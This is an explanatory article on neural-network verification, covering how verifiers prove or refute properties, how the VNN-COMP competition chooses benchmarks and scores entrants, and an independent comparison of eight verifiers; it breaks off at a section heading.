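# Neural network verification benchmarks: do they measure progress?

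## What a neural-network verifier decides and how verifiers are compared

A neural-network verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute that a neural network behaves as specified for every input in a given region. Testing cannot prove this, because the region normally contains infinitely many inputs and a network that passes every test may still fail on an untested one. A verifier instead reasons about the whole region at once. Developers mostly intend verifiers for safety-critical uses, such as driving, medical diagnosis and aircraft collision avoidance.

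Neural-network verifiers check narrow properties that can be stated exactly. They cannot prove that a classifier recognises cats correctly because, as Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, nobody can define that task mathematically, which is why people train a network for it. One property they can check is that small changes to an image do not change its class. Another, from Bollig (2026) in *Verification of Neural Networks*, is that a network that decides on loans ignores sensitive features of the applicant. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved, among other things, that the networks in an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close enough and on a collision course.

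### Instances and their outcomes

Researchers count verification results in instances. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), an instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, for example one classifier of handwritten digits checked around each of a hundred images.

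A property has a part about inputs and a part about outputs. If N is the network, X the permitted region of inputs and Y the set of acceptable outputs, the property reads:

N(x) lies in Y, for every x in X.

The most studied case is local robustness. Suppose a network computes one score N_i for each class i and picks the class with the highest score, and suppose it puts the image x₀ in class t. The network is locally robust at x₀, for a distance ε, if

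N_t(x) > N_j(x), for every class j ≠ t and every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single pixel, so the formula allows all pixels to change at once, each by up to ε, in any combination. A proof for x₀ does not guarantee anything about the other images in the set.

A verifier's run on an instance can end in five ways. The verifier may return "holds", meaning that no counterexample exists, "violated", meaning that it found one, or "unknown", meaning that its method stopped without a conclusion. It may also hit the time limit or crash, for instance because it runs out of memory.

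The answers "holds" and "violated" require very different evidence. A single input from X whose output falls outside Y proves that the property is violated. Anyone can check such a counterexample by running the network on it once, though rounding makes even this check delicate when the output lies very close to the boundary. To prove that the property holds, a verifier must rule out a counterexample at every point in X, which it can't do by testing inputs one at a time, however many it tries. As Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) put it in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, the verifier must show that no counterexample can exist and "not simply that none could be found".

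*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) explains that the competition states each problem as its negation, by asking whether there is an x in X for which N(x) lies outside Y. The answer is "sat" if such an x exists, which means the property is violated, and "unsat" if the property holds. The labels used in the literature can therefore seem reversed to readers who don't know how the problem is stated.

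A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" when the property is violated, and complete if it reaches a definite answer on every instance, given unlimited time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. It is also a property of the algorithm, so a bug in the implementation can still produce a false proof.

### A network with two neurons

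Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the most common building block of networks in this field. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A person can quickly see that y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1, but a verifier has only the weights to work from. Let the property to verify be y ≤ 1.5.

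The method that needs the least computation is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer. The simplest version uses intervals. The first neuron receives x, which lies between −1 and 1, so its output lies between 0 and 1. The second receives −x, which has the same limits, so its output does too. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, these limits don't prove the property. They don't refute it either, because the sum can't actually reach 2. That would require x to be 1 and −1 at once, but the interval calculation treats the two neurons' inputs as independent.

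A ReLU neuron is unstable if its computed input bounds include both negative and positive values, so that it may be on (passing its input through) or off (giving zero). Both neurons here are unstable. If x ranged only from 0.2 to 1, the first neuron would always be on and the second always off, the network would reduce to y = x, and the bounds would be exact.

That suggests splitting the region at x = 0. For x from 0 to 1, the second neuron's input is never positive, so its output is 0 and y is at most 1. For x from −1 to 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and y is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole region, so y stays below 1.5 throughout and the property holds. This method, called branch and bound, splits a problem into cases, bounds each one, and splits again wherever the bound is too loose, until every case is proved or a counterexample is found.

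If the limit is lowered to 0.9, the bound y ≤ 1 from the two halves is no longer enough. Further splitting cannot produce a proof, because x = 1 gives y = 1, and this one counterexample disproves the property. Many verifiers look for counterexamples with an adversarial attack, a fast search that usually follows gradients. Starting from x = 0.3, the output rises to the right, and a few steps in that direction reach an input that breaks the limit. An attack that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists. The inputs that break the 0.9 limit fill a tenth of the region, so ten random guesses would miss all of them about one time in three.

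Splitting is not the only remedy for loose bounds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe a family of methods that bound an unstable neuron with straight lines in place of constants. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, this gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without any splitting. The lines take a little more computation than intervals, but they preserve the relation between the two neurons. Much of the work on verifiers concerns this tradeoff between the computation spent on tighter bounds and the number of cases left to check.

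For images, where the input has thousands of dimensions, a verifier normally splits on a neuron and not directly on the input. This adds a constraint that the bound calculation can miss. Declaring the first neuron "on" replaces ReLU(x) by x, but it also implies x ≥ 0. Interval bounds that use the replacement without the constraint still allow x up to 1 and ReLU(−x) up to 1, so the bound is 2 again. Earlier bound-propagation methods had this weakness, and verifiers had to call slower linear-programming solvers to enforce the splits. Wang and colleagues included each split in the bound calculation as an extra adjustable term, fast enough to run on graphics processors (GPUs).

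### Why every comparison needs a time limit

Each unstable neuron is either on or off, so k of them allow up to 2^k combinations. The example has two unstable neurons and four combinations, two of which occur only at the single point x = 0. The ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues studied have 300 ReLU neurons each, which allows up to 2^300 combinations, a 91-digit number. A verifier almost never has to check every case, because one good bound can settle a huge number of them at once, and Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the neurons. In the worst case, though, the number of cases to check can still grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons.

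Probably no method can quickly decide, in every case, whether a ReLU network has a counterexample in a given region, because the problem is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds them quickly. Katz and colleagues announced the NP-completeness result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof and repaired them.

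Their repair shows that the difficulty lies in choosing which neurons are on and which are off. Once that choice is fixed, only a linear program remains, and solvers handle those in polynomial time, that is, in time bounded by a power of the problem's size. Verification is therefore tractable for networks with a bounded number of ReLU neurons, whatever else they contain. For the other half of the proof, Sälzer and Lange translate each logic puzzle into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The network's inputs are real numbers, but the puzzle's variables are true or false, so the network must force each input to be 0 or 1. It does so with the function from the worked example, shifted by a half, because |x − ½| − ½ equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

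Restricting the networks does not make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange show that it stays hard with a single layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it stays hard for networks only four neurons wide. A counterexample is a short certificate that anyone can check, but no known kind of certificate for "holds" stays short for every network, so the asymmetry between the two definite answers is not just a product of current software.

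NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many instances that people care about turn out to be easy. But no time limit is long enough for every instance, so an organiser who wants to compare verifiers has to choose a cutoff.

### Families of verifier, and the competition

Some verifiers turn the network and the negated property into constraints and search for values that satisfy all of them. They use either SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers, which combine logical search with arithmetic, or mixed-integer solvers. Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues, is an SMT solver. A mixed-integer encoding gives each unstable neuron a variable that must be 0 or 1.

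Reachable-set methods enclose the whole input region in a geometric shape, push the shape through the network layer by layer, and check whether the result stays within the acceptable outputs. For the shape, the verifiers nnenum and NNV use star sets, and CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, which are simpler and symmetric.

GPU bound propagation with branch and bound computes linear bounds for many subproblems in parallel and splits those that remain unresolved. The best-known verifier of this kind, α,β-CROWN, builds on the method of Wang and colleagues and won the competition in 2021, 2022 and 2026.

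The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. It now runs all entrants on cloud machines of equal cost and uses standard file formats, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 3,373 instances in its regular track, and it ranked the tools by points for correct answers minus a heavy penalty for wrong ones.

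The families overlap. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet, another early SMT-based verifier, are both special cases of branch and bound that differ in how they choose splits and compute bounds. NeuralSAT, a current entrant, combines an SMT-style search with computed bounds. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) instead divides verifiers into reachability, optimisation and search methods. It also notes that some methods that over-approximate the set of possible outputs return "violated" as soon as the enclosing shape crosses the boundary, even though the property may hold. In the worked example, such a method would compute the interval from 0 to 2 and wrongly reject y ≤ 1.5. VNN-COMP removes this ambiguity by requiring an actual input that violates the property when verifiers disagree.

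### Four meanings of progress

When researchers report that verification has advanced, they most often mean that verifiers solve more instances. This claim is the easiest to quantify, but it also depends most on which instances are chosen. Brix and colleagues, who include organisers of the competition, concede that changes in benchmarks and tools make progress from year to year hard to track. One benchmark from 2020 stayed on, unscored, for the next two years, but by then it was saturated, meaning that so few of its instances remained unsolved that it could hardly show further improvement.

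A different claim is that verifiers solve the same instances faster. Wang and colleagues report speed-ups of up to a thousandfold over branch and bound with linear-programming solvers on standard image benchmarks. Greater speed increases the number of solved instances only when it brings a solving time under the time limit. Cutting a proof from ten minutes to one adds a solved instance if the limit is five minutes, but not if it is twenty. Part of any gain between 2020 and 2022 may also come from the hardware, since all teams used CPUs in 2020 and the top three had moved to GPUs by 2022.

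Progress could also mean verifying larger networks or different kinds of network. The networks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, and some contain components other than ReLU. But size is a poor guide to difficulty. Bunel and colleagues stress that the distance ε matters as well as the size of the network. If ε is small enough, nearly every neuron is stable, and even an enormous network is close to linear in the region. A proof about a very large network may therefore be a smaller achievement than one about a modest network with a larger ε.

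Finally, the answers could become more trustworthy. The number of solved instances is a poor measure of this because the organisers generally do not know the correct answers beforehand, as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge. If a verifier returns "holds" and nobody produces a counterexample, the answer counts as correct. A team that fixes an unsound shortcut, or starts to account properly for rounding errors, may well solve fewer instances.

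## How VNN-COMP chooses its problems and adds up the scores

Each year, VNN-COMP's organisers invite new benchmarks and carry over old ones. The teams that enter verifiers vote on which benchmarks count towards the main ranking, and they also supply many of them.

### Who proposes the benchmarks

The first contest, in 2020, had five benchmarks and no winner. In 2021 each team could propose one benchmark. In 2022, as Brix and colleagues describe, a team could submit or endorse up to two, and endorsement let companies without a verifier contribute problems.

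By 2026 the regular track, which decides the main ranking, had grown to 24 benchmarks. Judging by the names Ladner and colleagues list, members of that year's competing teams proposed at least 13 of them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven: two sets of convolutional image classifiers, a set of vision transformers, an object detector, a quadrotor controller, networks for database and video-streaming systems, and SoundnessBench, a test for false proofs. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who works on the verifiers nnenum and Vibecheck, proposed three, two of them with colleagues. The NeuralSAT, CORA and SuperSimple teams proposed one each. Contributors from outside the competing teams included Collins Aerospace, which provided networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last, and a group from Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which provided networks that predict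 settings for a power grid.

It is a small field. Six of the nine people who wrote up the 2026 results also worked on a verifier in the contest.

A team that proposes a benchmark has known its networks for longer than its rivals have, and it can pick problems that suit its own method. The organisers protect against this mainly by asking proposers, on the VNN-COMP website, for a way to generate instances from a random seed, so that the final run can use instances the teams have not practised on. Teams also fix their settings before the final instances become public, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. This makes it hard to tune a verifier to individual instances, but Brix and colleagues note that teams may tune to each benchmark, and in practice tune to each network too. Some benchmarks also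 have nothing to randomise, such as ACAS Xu, which still consists of its original ten properties, checked on the same 45 networks.

Brix and colleagues defend open proposals by noting that researchers often introduce a new method together with new benchmarks, and may spend more time tuning that method than the ones they compare it with. In a shared pool, every team has to attempt problems that its rivals picked. Proposals from industry also show which verifiers suit specialised problems.

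The 2026 results allow a rough test of whether a team benefits from proposing benchmarks. α,β-CROWN got the top score of 100 on all 17 benchmarks that its team had not proposed, and fell short of 100 on three of the seven that it had. Leaving out those seven changes its lead over the runner-up, Vibecheck, from about 65 points to about 67, so α,β-CROWN does not owe its first place to the benchmarks its team proposed.

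The seven benchmarks matter more for PyRAT, which came third. α,β-CROWN beat it by about 38 points per benchmark on those seven and by about 16 on the others, so the seven account for half of the total gap. The team may have chosen problems that suit its method, or harder problems on which any stronger verifier would pull further ahead. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

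### The vote

Since 2024 the organisers have split the benchmarks into two tracks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the tool participants vote for it. A benchmark with fewer votes, but at least one, goes into the extended track, which has its own ranking. In both 2025 and 2026 every benchmark received at least one vote, so the organisers scored them all. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026, while the extended track shrank from nine to six.

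Neither year's rules give a reason for the vote, but workload is a plausible one. Supporting a benchmark can take a team a lot of programming, and before the vote existed, Brix and colleagues thought that scoring every benchmark from earlier years would place "an undue burden on participants". With a vote, a benchmark that few verifiers can read stays out of the main ranking but isn't removed altogether.

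But voting probably favours problems that verifiers can already handle. In 2026 the competition introduced version 2.0 of its property format, VNN-LIB, which can express properties that the old version could not, such as those involving several networks at once. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track exist only in the new format, while all 24 in the regular track also come in the old one. Only six of the 13 verifiers appear in the extended ranking, which α,β-CROWN won with the maximum of 600 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 574 and PyRAT with 478.

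### What the benchmarks contain and what proposers leave out

Most of the regular track concerns classifiers. Ten of the 24 benchmarks check local robustness or a close variant of it. Nine of these use images, and one, safeNLP, uses sentences that another model has converted into lists of 30 numbers. The ten benchmarks contain 2,155 of the 3,373 instances, or 64%, and safeNLP alone contains 1,080. Four other benchmarks, with only 338 instances in total, concern the control of aircraft and other machines. The rest include benchmarks for the power grid, the database systems, an image generator and some purely synthetic networks.

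A random sample of images can contain many instances that a quick attack refutes or that plain bound propagation proves. These instances do little to distinguish verifiers, so some proposers remove them. The 2023 vision transformer benchmark has the most thorough filter. Its proposers took images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and allowed each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range. They ran a gradient attack from 1,000 starting points, with 100 steps each, and discarded every image for which it found a counterexample. They also discarded every image for which a simple bound-propagation method found a proof. They then drew 100 of the remaining images for each of two networks.

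For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two image benchmarks from 2022, the same team removed the instances it could prove with plain CROWN, the bound-propagation method that α,β-CROWN builds on. Here the team kept some instances with counterexamples, about 18% for CIFAR-100, to catch verifiers that return false proofs.

The power-grid benchmark's proposers tried different region sizes and permitted errors, and chose values at which a simple attack failed to find a counterexample. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed a benchmark of networks from certified training (training that makes robustness easier to prove), grouped candidates by how long α,β-CROWN took on them and drew a fixed number from each group.

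Most of the other descriptions mention no filter for difficulty. The safeNLP proposers drew instances at random until they filled the available time. The traffic-sign proposers picked three random images for each of three networks and tried five distances around each image.

Filtering changes what a solving rate means. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the CIFAR-100 instances in 2026, but its own team had already removed the instances that plain CROWN could prove. The rate would presumably be higher on an unfiltered sample of images. The filter also works as intended. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant that tries an attack and then CROWN-style bounds without splitting, proved none of the CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet instances.

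Removing the counterexamples makes false proofs harder to detect. The transformer benchmark's proposers warn that it may fail to reveal unsound verifiers for this reason. In 2026 no verifier found a counterexample to any of its 200 instances. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, returned "holds" on all 200, while α,β-CROWN came second with 123. On CIFAR-100, ACT had solved a quarter of the instances and α,β-CROWN four fifths. ACT's 200 answers earned full points and may all be right, but the contest had no way to detect it if they were wrong.

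### How an answer earns points

Under the 2026 rules, a verifier earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether "holds" or "violated", and loses 150 points for a wrong one. It gets zero points for an instance if it runs out of time, crashes or returns "unknown".

The first scoring system, described in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021), was more elaborate. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 100. A counterexample earned only 1 point if random tests or a simple attack could find one. The fastest verifier on each solved instance received 2 extra points and the second fastest received 1. To compare running times, the organisers first subtracted each program's startup time, then counted anything under a second as one second and treated times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal.

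Some programs took longer to start on a GPU than on a CPU, and the standard way of measuring start-up time put GPU runs at a disadvantage, so Bak and colleagues also published scores with a different correction for start-up time. When verifiers contradicted each other, the organisers decided by majority vote which answer was right. Either ERAN or OVAL came third, depending on how one measured start-up time and counted the votes.

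On an easy counterexample, the speed bonus raised the fastest verifier's score from 1 point to 3, though the bonus was small compared with 10 points. A team could therefore gain a good deal by being a fraction of a second faster on problems that everybody solved. The bonus was gone by 2025 at the latest. Kaulen and colleagues describe its absence as a departure from previous years. It did not return in 2026, so a verifier that answers just before the time limit now earns as much as one that answers immediately.

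The organisers dropped the discount for easy counterexamples in 2022, and this still affects the scores. SuperSimple used a standard gradient attack to find a counterexample for each of the 662 safeNLP instances known to have one. It proved only 161 of the 418 instances where the property holds, but scored 76 out of 100 on the benchmark. If that attack had counted as simple under the 2021 rules, each counterexample would have earned a tenth as many points, and SuperSimple would have scored about 47.

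Also in 2022, the organisers replaced the majority vote with the current rule, under which a verifier that reports a disputed violation must supply a counterexample or lose points. The penalty rose from 100 to 150 points at some point after 2022.

A larger penalty makes guessing less attractive. If a verifier answers without proof and is right with probability p, its expected gain in points is

10p − 150(1 − p),

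which is positive only when p exceeds 93.75%. With the old penalty of 100 the threshold was about 91%. One entrant plays these odds openly. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and returns "holds" if the extremes it has found stay within the permitted range. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. In 2026 SobolBox received points for 204 of them. It also drew two penalties, both on the image-generator benchmark, where they cancelled the points from 19 correct answers.

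### From points to scores

The organisers do not simply add up the points. For each benchmark they divide a verifier's points by the highest number that any verifier reached there and multiply by 100. If a verifier gives c correct and w wrong answers, and the best verifier has P points, the benchmark score is

100 × (10c − 150w) / P.

The overall score is the sum over all benchmarks, so the maximum in the 2026 regular track was 2,400.

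Every benchmark thus carries the same weight, however many instances it has, so the value of a single instance varies widely. Cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems, has 12 instances. The best verifiers solved them all, which made each one worth 8.3 points of the overall score. The best verifiers also solved all 1,080 instances of safeNLP, but each of those was worth only 0.09 points, a ninetieth as much.

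The effect of a wrong answer on the score varies in the same way. A perfect result on cersyve earns 120 points before the division, less than the penalty for one wrong answer. nnenum gave three correct answers and one wrong one on this benchmark, which left it with −120 points and a score of 0. On safeNLP it gave 841 correct and 54 wrong answers and still scored 2.9.

The published rules do not specify how to treat a negative benchmark total, but the results show that the organisers raise it to zero. NeuralSAT had −3,270 points on safeNLP and −930 on SoundnessBench, and its overall score is the sum of its other benchmark scores. Agate, an early prototype with a last-minute bug in how it reported counterexamples, had a negative total on all 17 benchmarks for which results appear, and it finished with 0. Without this floor, NeuralSAT's overall score would have been 206 points lower, though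 it would still have finished fourth. Once a tool's total on a benchmark falls to zero, further wrong answers do not lower its score. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT's first 65 wrong answers cancelled all the points from its 963 correct ones, so the remaining 21 had no effect on its score.

A score of 100 means that no other verifier did better on the benchmark that year. The best verifier would score 100 even if it solved only one instance in fifty. In 2026, the lowest share of instances solved by a verifier scoring 100 was 63%, on the certified-training benchmark, where α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60.

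Scores are scaled to the best verifier's result, so one team's result can change every other team's score. α,β-CROWN's 123 proofs on the vision transformers earned 61.5 points because ACT had 200 proofs. Without ACT, they would have earned 100. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and one wrong one, for 440 points before scaling, while Vibecheck gave 53 correct answers and no wrong ones, for 530. After scaling, Vibecheck scored 100 and α,β-CROWN 83. If α,β-CROWN had returned "unknown" on the instance it got wrong, it would have scored 100 and Vibecheck about 90.

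### Is equal weighting fair?

The main argument for weighting benchmarks equally is that the number of instances in a benchmark depends largely on its time limits. The rules cap the sum of all time limits in a benchmark at six hours. SafeNLP reaches the cap with 1,080 instances of 20 seconds each, while the benchmark built on VGGNet-16, the largest network in the track, reaches it with 18 instances that average 20 minutes. In a plain count of solved instances, safeNLP would make up 32% of the regular track and VGGNet-16 about half a percent, only because one network is small and the other is large.

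Two benchmarks exceed the cap. The time limits add up to 15.0 hours for LinearizeNN, which concerns a controller for taxiing aircraft, and 11.5 hours for the power-grid benchmark. Ladner and colleagues do not explain these exceptions. The extra time does not affect the weights, since every benchmark counts for 100 points, but it may have helped slower verifiers. Nine verifiers solved all 60 LinearizeNN instances, with an average limit of 15 minutes per instance instead of the six minutes the cap would have allowed.

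Weighting benchmarks equally also favours verifiers that support many of them. A verifier that can't read a benchmark's networks loses up to 100 points, even if the benchmark has only a dozen instances. Brix and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking favours verifiers that support everything. They see this as a valuable incentive to build methods that carry over easily to new problems, but worry that it deters new teams, and they point to a growing number of teams that register but never submit a verifier.

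Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent that is still in development, shows the effect. It handles only ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers, and its scores average 91 over the 11 benchmarks where it has results. NNV averages about 60 over 19 benchmarks, but it finished fifth and Bright seventh.

### The 2026 ranking and how firm it is

The table gives each verifier's official score in the regular track, the number of instances it solved, and the place it would have taken if the organisers had counted solved instances and ignored wrong answers.

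| Verifier | Official score | Instances solved | Place by instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 2 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 4 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 6 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 7 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 5 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 8 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 10 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 9 |
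| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 12 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 13 |

The first four places stay the same under a plain count of solved instances. Bright rises from seventh to fifth, largely because 937 of its 2,048 solved instances come from safeNLP. NNV and CORA each drop a place, and SuperSimple and ACT, which are only seven instances apart, swap places.

PyRAT's third place is less secure than the table suggests. PyRAT solved 42 more instances than NeuralSAT in total, but 42 fewer when safeNLP is excluded. The penalties for wrong answers matter even more. If NeuralSAT had returned "unknown" wherever it gave a wrong answer, it would have scored about 1,866 and overtaken PyRAT. The official order of the two verifiers therefore reflects their reliability more than how much each can solve, which seems reasonable for programs meant to give guarantees.

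First place also depends on a few instances. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both scored 100 on 13 of the 24 benchmarks, so the 65.4-point gap between them came from the other 11. The traffic signs benchmark alone contributed 38.9 of those points. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples there and Vibecheck found 22, and no verifier proved any instance. Those 14 extra counterexamples made up more than half of the winning margin, while 14 more answers on safeNLP would have been worth 1.3 points.

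A different vote could even have changed the winner. In an overview of the benchmarks, Ladner and colleagues label 16 as regular and nine as extended, which contradicts their results tables. The numbers were the same in 2025, so the labels are probably left over from that year. On those 16 benchmarks alone, Vibecheck would have won the 2026 contest by about 1,592 points to 1,582, although α,β-CROWN solved 19 more instances. α,β-CROWN would have lost because of its one wrong answer on SoundnessBench, which shifted the gap between the two verifiers by about 27 points in Vibecheck's favor.

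The scoring method has affected lower rankings before. When Kaulen and colleagues tried an alternative scheme in 2025, NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place. α,β-CROWN won that year as well, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

These scores cannot be compared between years, because the organisers measure each verifier against that year's best result. If every verifier in the 2026 contest had solved half as many instances of each benchmark, with no wrong answers in either case, all the scores would have been the same. Measuring progress would require counting solved instances on benchmarks that do not change. Ladner and colleagues list scored benchmarks for measuring progress among their ideas for future contests, as Brix and colleagues did three years earlier.

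## An independent comparison that found no single best verifier

VNN-COMP's ranking shows which verifier solves the most instances, but not whether lower-ranked verifiers solve any that the winner can't. A user needs only the winner if it can solve everything the others solve. Otherwise, the user gains from running several verifiers, and a new one can be worth having even if it finishes seventh.

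In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) compared eight verifiers that other people had developed and concluded that no single one was best on all instances. Their data support this conclusion, but also suggest that a good part of the result is due more to software errors than to differences between algorithms.

### How research papers choose their comparisons

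König and colleagues write that researchers who introduce a verifier typically test it on a few benchmarks, often ones they made for the new method, and that it is often unclear why they chose the verifiers they compare it with. As a result, researchers claim that several different methods are the state of the art, although nobody has compared these methods directly. The networks tested are mostly classifiers for CIFAR-10 or for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. König and colleagues do not count how many papers follow these practices.

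Researchers also choose the distance ε, and their choice can change how verifiers rank. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, an earlier workshop version of the study, König, Bosman and colleagues report values from 1/255 (about 0.004) to 0.05 in the literature. The verifier Marabou fell far behind most other CPU verifiers on MNIST at small ε but matched or beat them at the larger values. VeriNet and nnenum almost tied at ε = 0.012, solving 1,799 and 1,754 of 2,500 MNIST instances. At ε = 0.2, VeriNet solved 1,434 and nnenum 595, going by the failures that König and colleagues list.

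### Eight verifiers and 79 networks

For their comparison, König and colleagues collected 79 networks from earlier work, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. The 2022 competition had 17 networks for the same kind of test. König and colleagues checked each network's local robustness around 100 images, which makes 7,900 instances for each value of ε. The main results use ε = 0.012, the median of the values they found in the literature. They repeated the tests with eight other values between 0.004 and 0.04. All the tests together took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

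The comparison covered only complete verifiers. Each had finished in the top five of VNN-COMP in 2021 or 2022, or was compatible with DNNV, a program that translates networks and properties into each verifier's input format. The comparison left out verifiers with a newer replacement, such as Reluplex, which Marabou supersedes.

Five of the eight verifiers run on CPUs. Marabou is an SMT solver, BaBSB is a branch-and-bound verifier by Bunel and colleagues, and nnenum uses star sets. Neurify and VeriNet compute bounds as formulas in the network's inputs, and VeriNet adds a gradient search for counterexamples. The other three, BaDNB, MN-BaB and β-CROWN (the method behind α,β-CROWN), run on GPUs and all use branch and bound.

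Every verifier had an hour per instance. Each CPU verifier got one processor core and 3 GB of memory, and each GPU verifier got a whole graphics card. König and colleagues left all settings at their defaults because they wanted to know how the verifiers perform for someone who downloads and runs them without tuning, whereas competition teams tune their verifiers to the benchmarks.

### What the verifiers solved

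The largest category consists of networks whose only nonlinear component is ReLU. It has 2,500 instances for each of the two image collections.

| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST solved | MNIST average time (s) | CIFAR-10 solved | CIFAR-10 average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 3,241 | 307 | 2,924 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 1,801 | 400 | 2,153 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 1,964 | 915 | 235 |
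| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 389 | 76 | 3,337 |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 263 | 841 | 500 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 1,760 | 2,332 | 116 |
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 96 | 1,828 | 814 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 325 | 1,639 | 1,110 |

The average times mostly reflect how many instances a verifier failed to solve, because each failure counts as a full hour. They cover only instances that at least one verifier on the same type of hardware solved. Neurify's average on MNIST, for example, was 1,964 seconds, which works out to about seven seconds for each instance it solved and an hour for each of the 1,042 that it didn't solve but another CPU verifier did.

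The CIFAR-10 results mainly measure how well verifiers find counterexamples. Of the 2,364 instances that at least one GPU verifier solved, 2,262 were violations, as were 946 of the 972 that at least one CPU verifier solved. nnenum came last on CIFAR-10 with 76 solved instances, but it proved 26 of them, more than any other CPU verifier. Neurify led the CPU verifiers with 915 solved instances and proved only 20. On MNIST, the property held in more than nine out of ten solved instances.

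The other categories contain networks with tanh or sigmoid, smooth functions sometimes used in place of ReLU, and networks with max pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Few verifiers could handle these networks. The next table lists the verifiers that König and colleagues tried, with average times in brackets.

| Category (MNIST / CIFAR-10 instances) | Verifier | MNIST solved | CIFAR-10 solved |
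|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU and max pooling (400 / 100) | Marabou | 5 (57 s) | 0 |
| | BaDNB | 85 (1,399 s) | 0 |
| | β-CROWN | 128 (0.4 s) | 0 |
| | MN-BaB | 115 (366 s) | 64 (0.008 s) |
| Tanh (600 / 600) | VeriNet | 556 (55 s) | 0 |
| | β-CROWN | 319 (1.2 s) | 497 (0.7 s) |
| | MN-BaB | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid (600 / 600) | Marabou | 0 | 0 |
| | VeriNet | 581 (55 s) | 0 |
| | β-CROWN | 306 (13 s) | 538 (60 s) |
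| | MN-BaB | 305 (24 s) | 338 (1,376 s) |

### Many failures were errors

Some runs timed out, and many others ended in an error, even though all the networks were in the ONNX format, which all these verifiers should in principle be able to read. König and colleagues traced some of these errors to unsupported network structures and left most of the others unexplained.

On the ReLU networks for CIFAR-10, each CPU verifier returned an error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 instances. Neurify could process only 1,100 instances, of which it solved 915. On MNIST, Neurify returned an error on 1,000 instances, mostly because it accepts only images with two or four dimensions and many of the networks expect three. Some of these errors may come from DNNV rather than the verifiers. König and colleagues acknowledge that the verifiers' standalone versions might avoid some of them, and that DNNV's copy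 of VeriNet was out of date.

nnenum's failures on MNIST had a different cause, since it ran out of memory on all 746 instances it left unsolved. With 30 GB in place of 3 GB it solved only about 79 more and ran out of time on the rest.

The GPU verifiers hardly ever reached the time limit. β-CROWN left 253 of the MNIST instances unsolved, 251 of them because of errors. BaDNB left 1,312 unsolved, all because of errors.

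### Two measures of what a verifier adds

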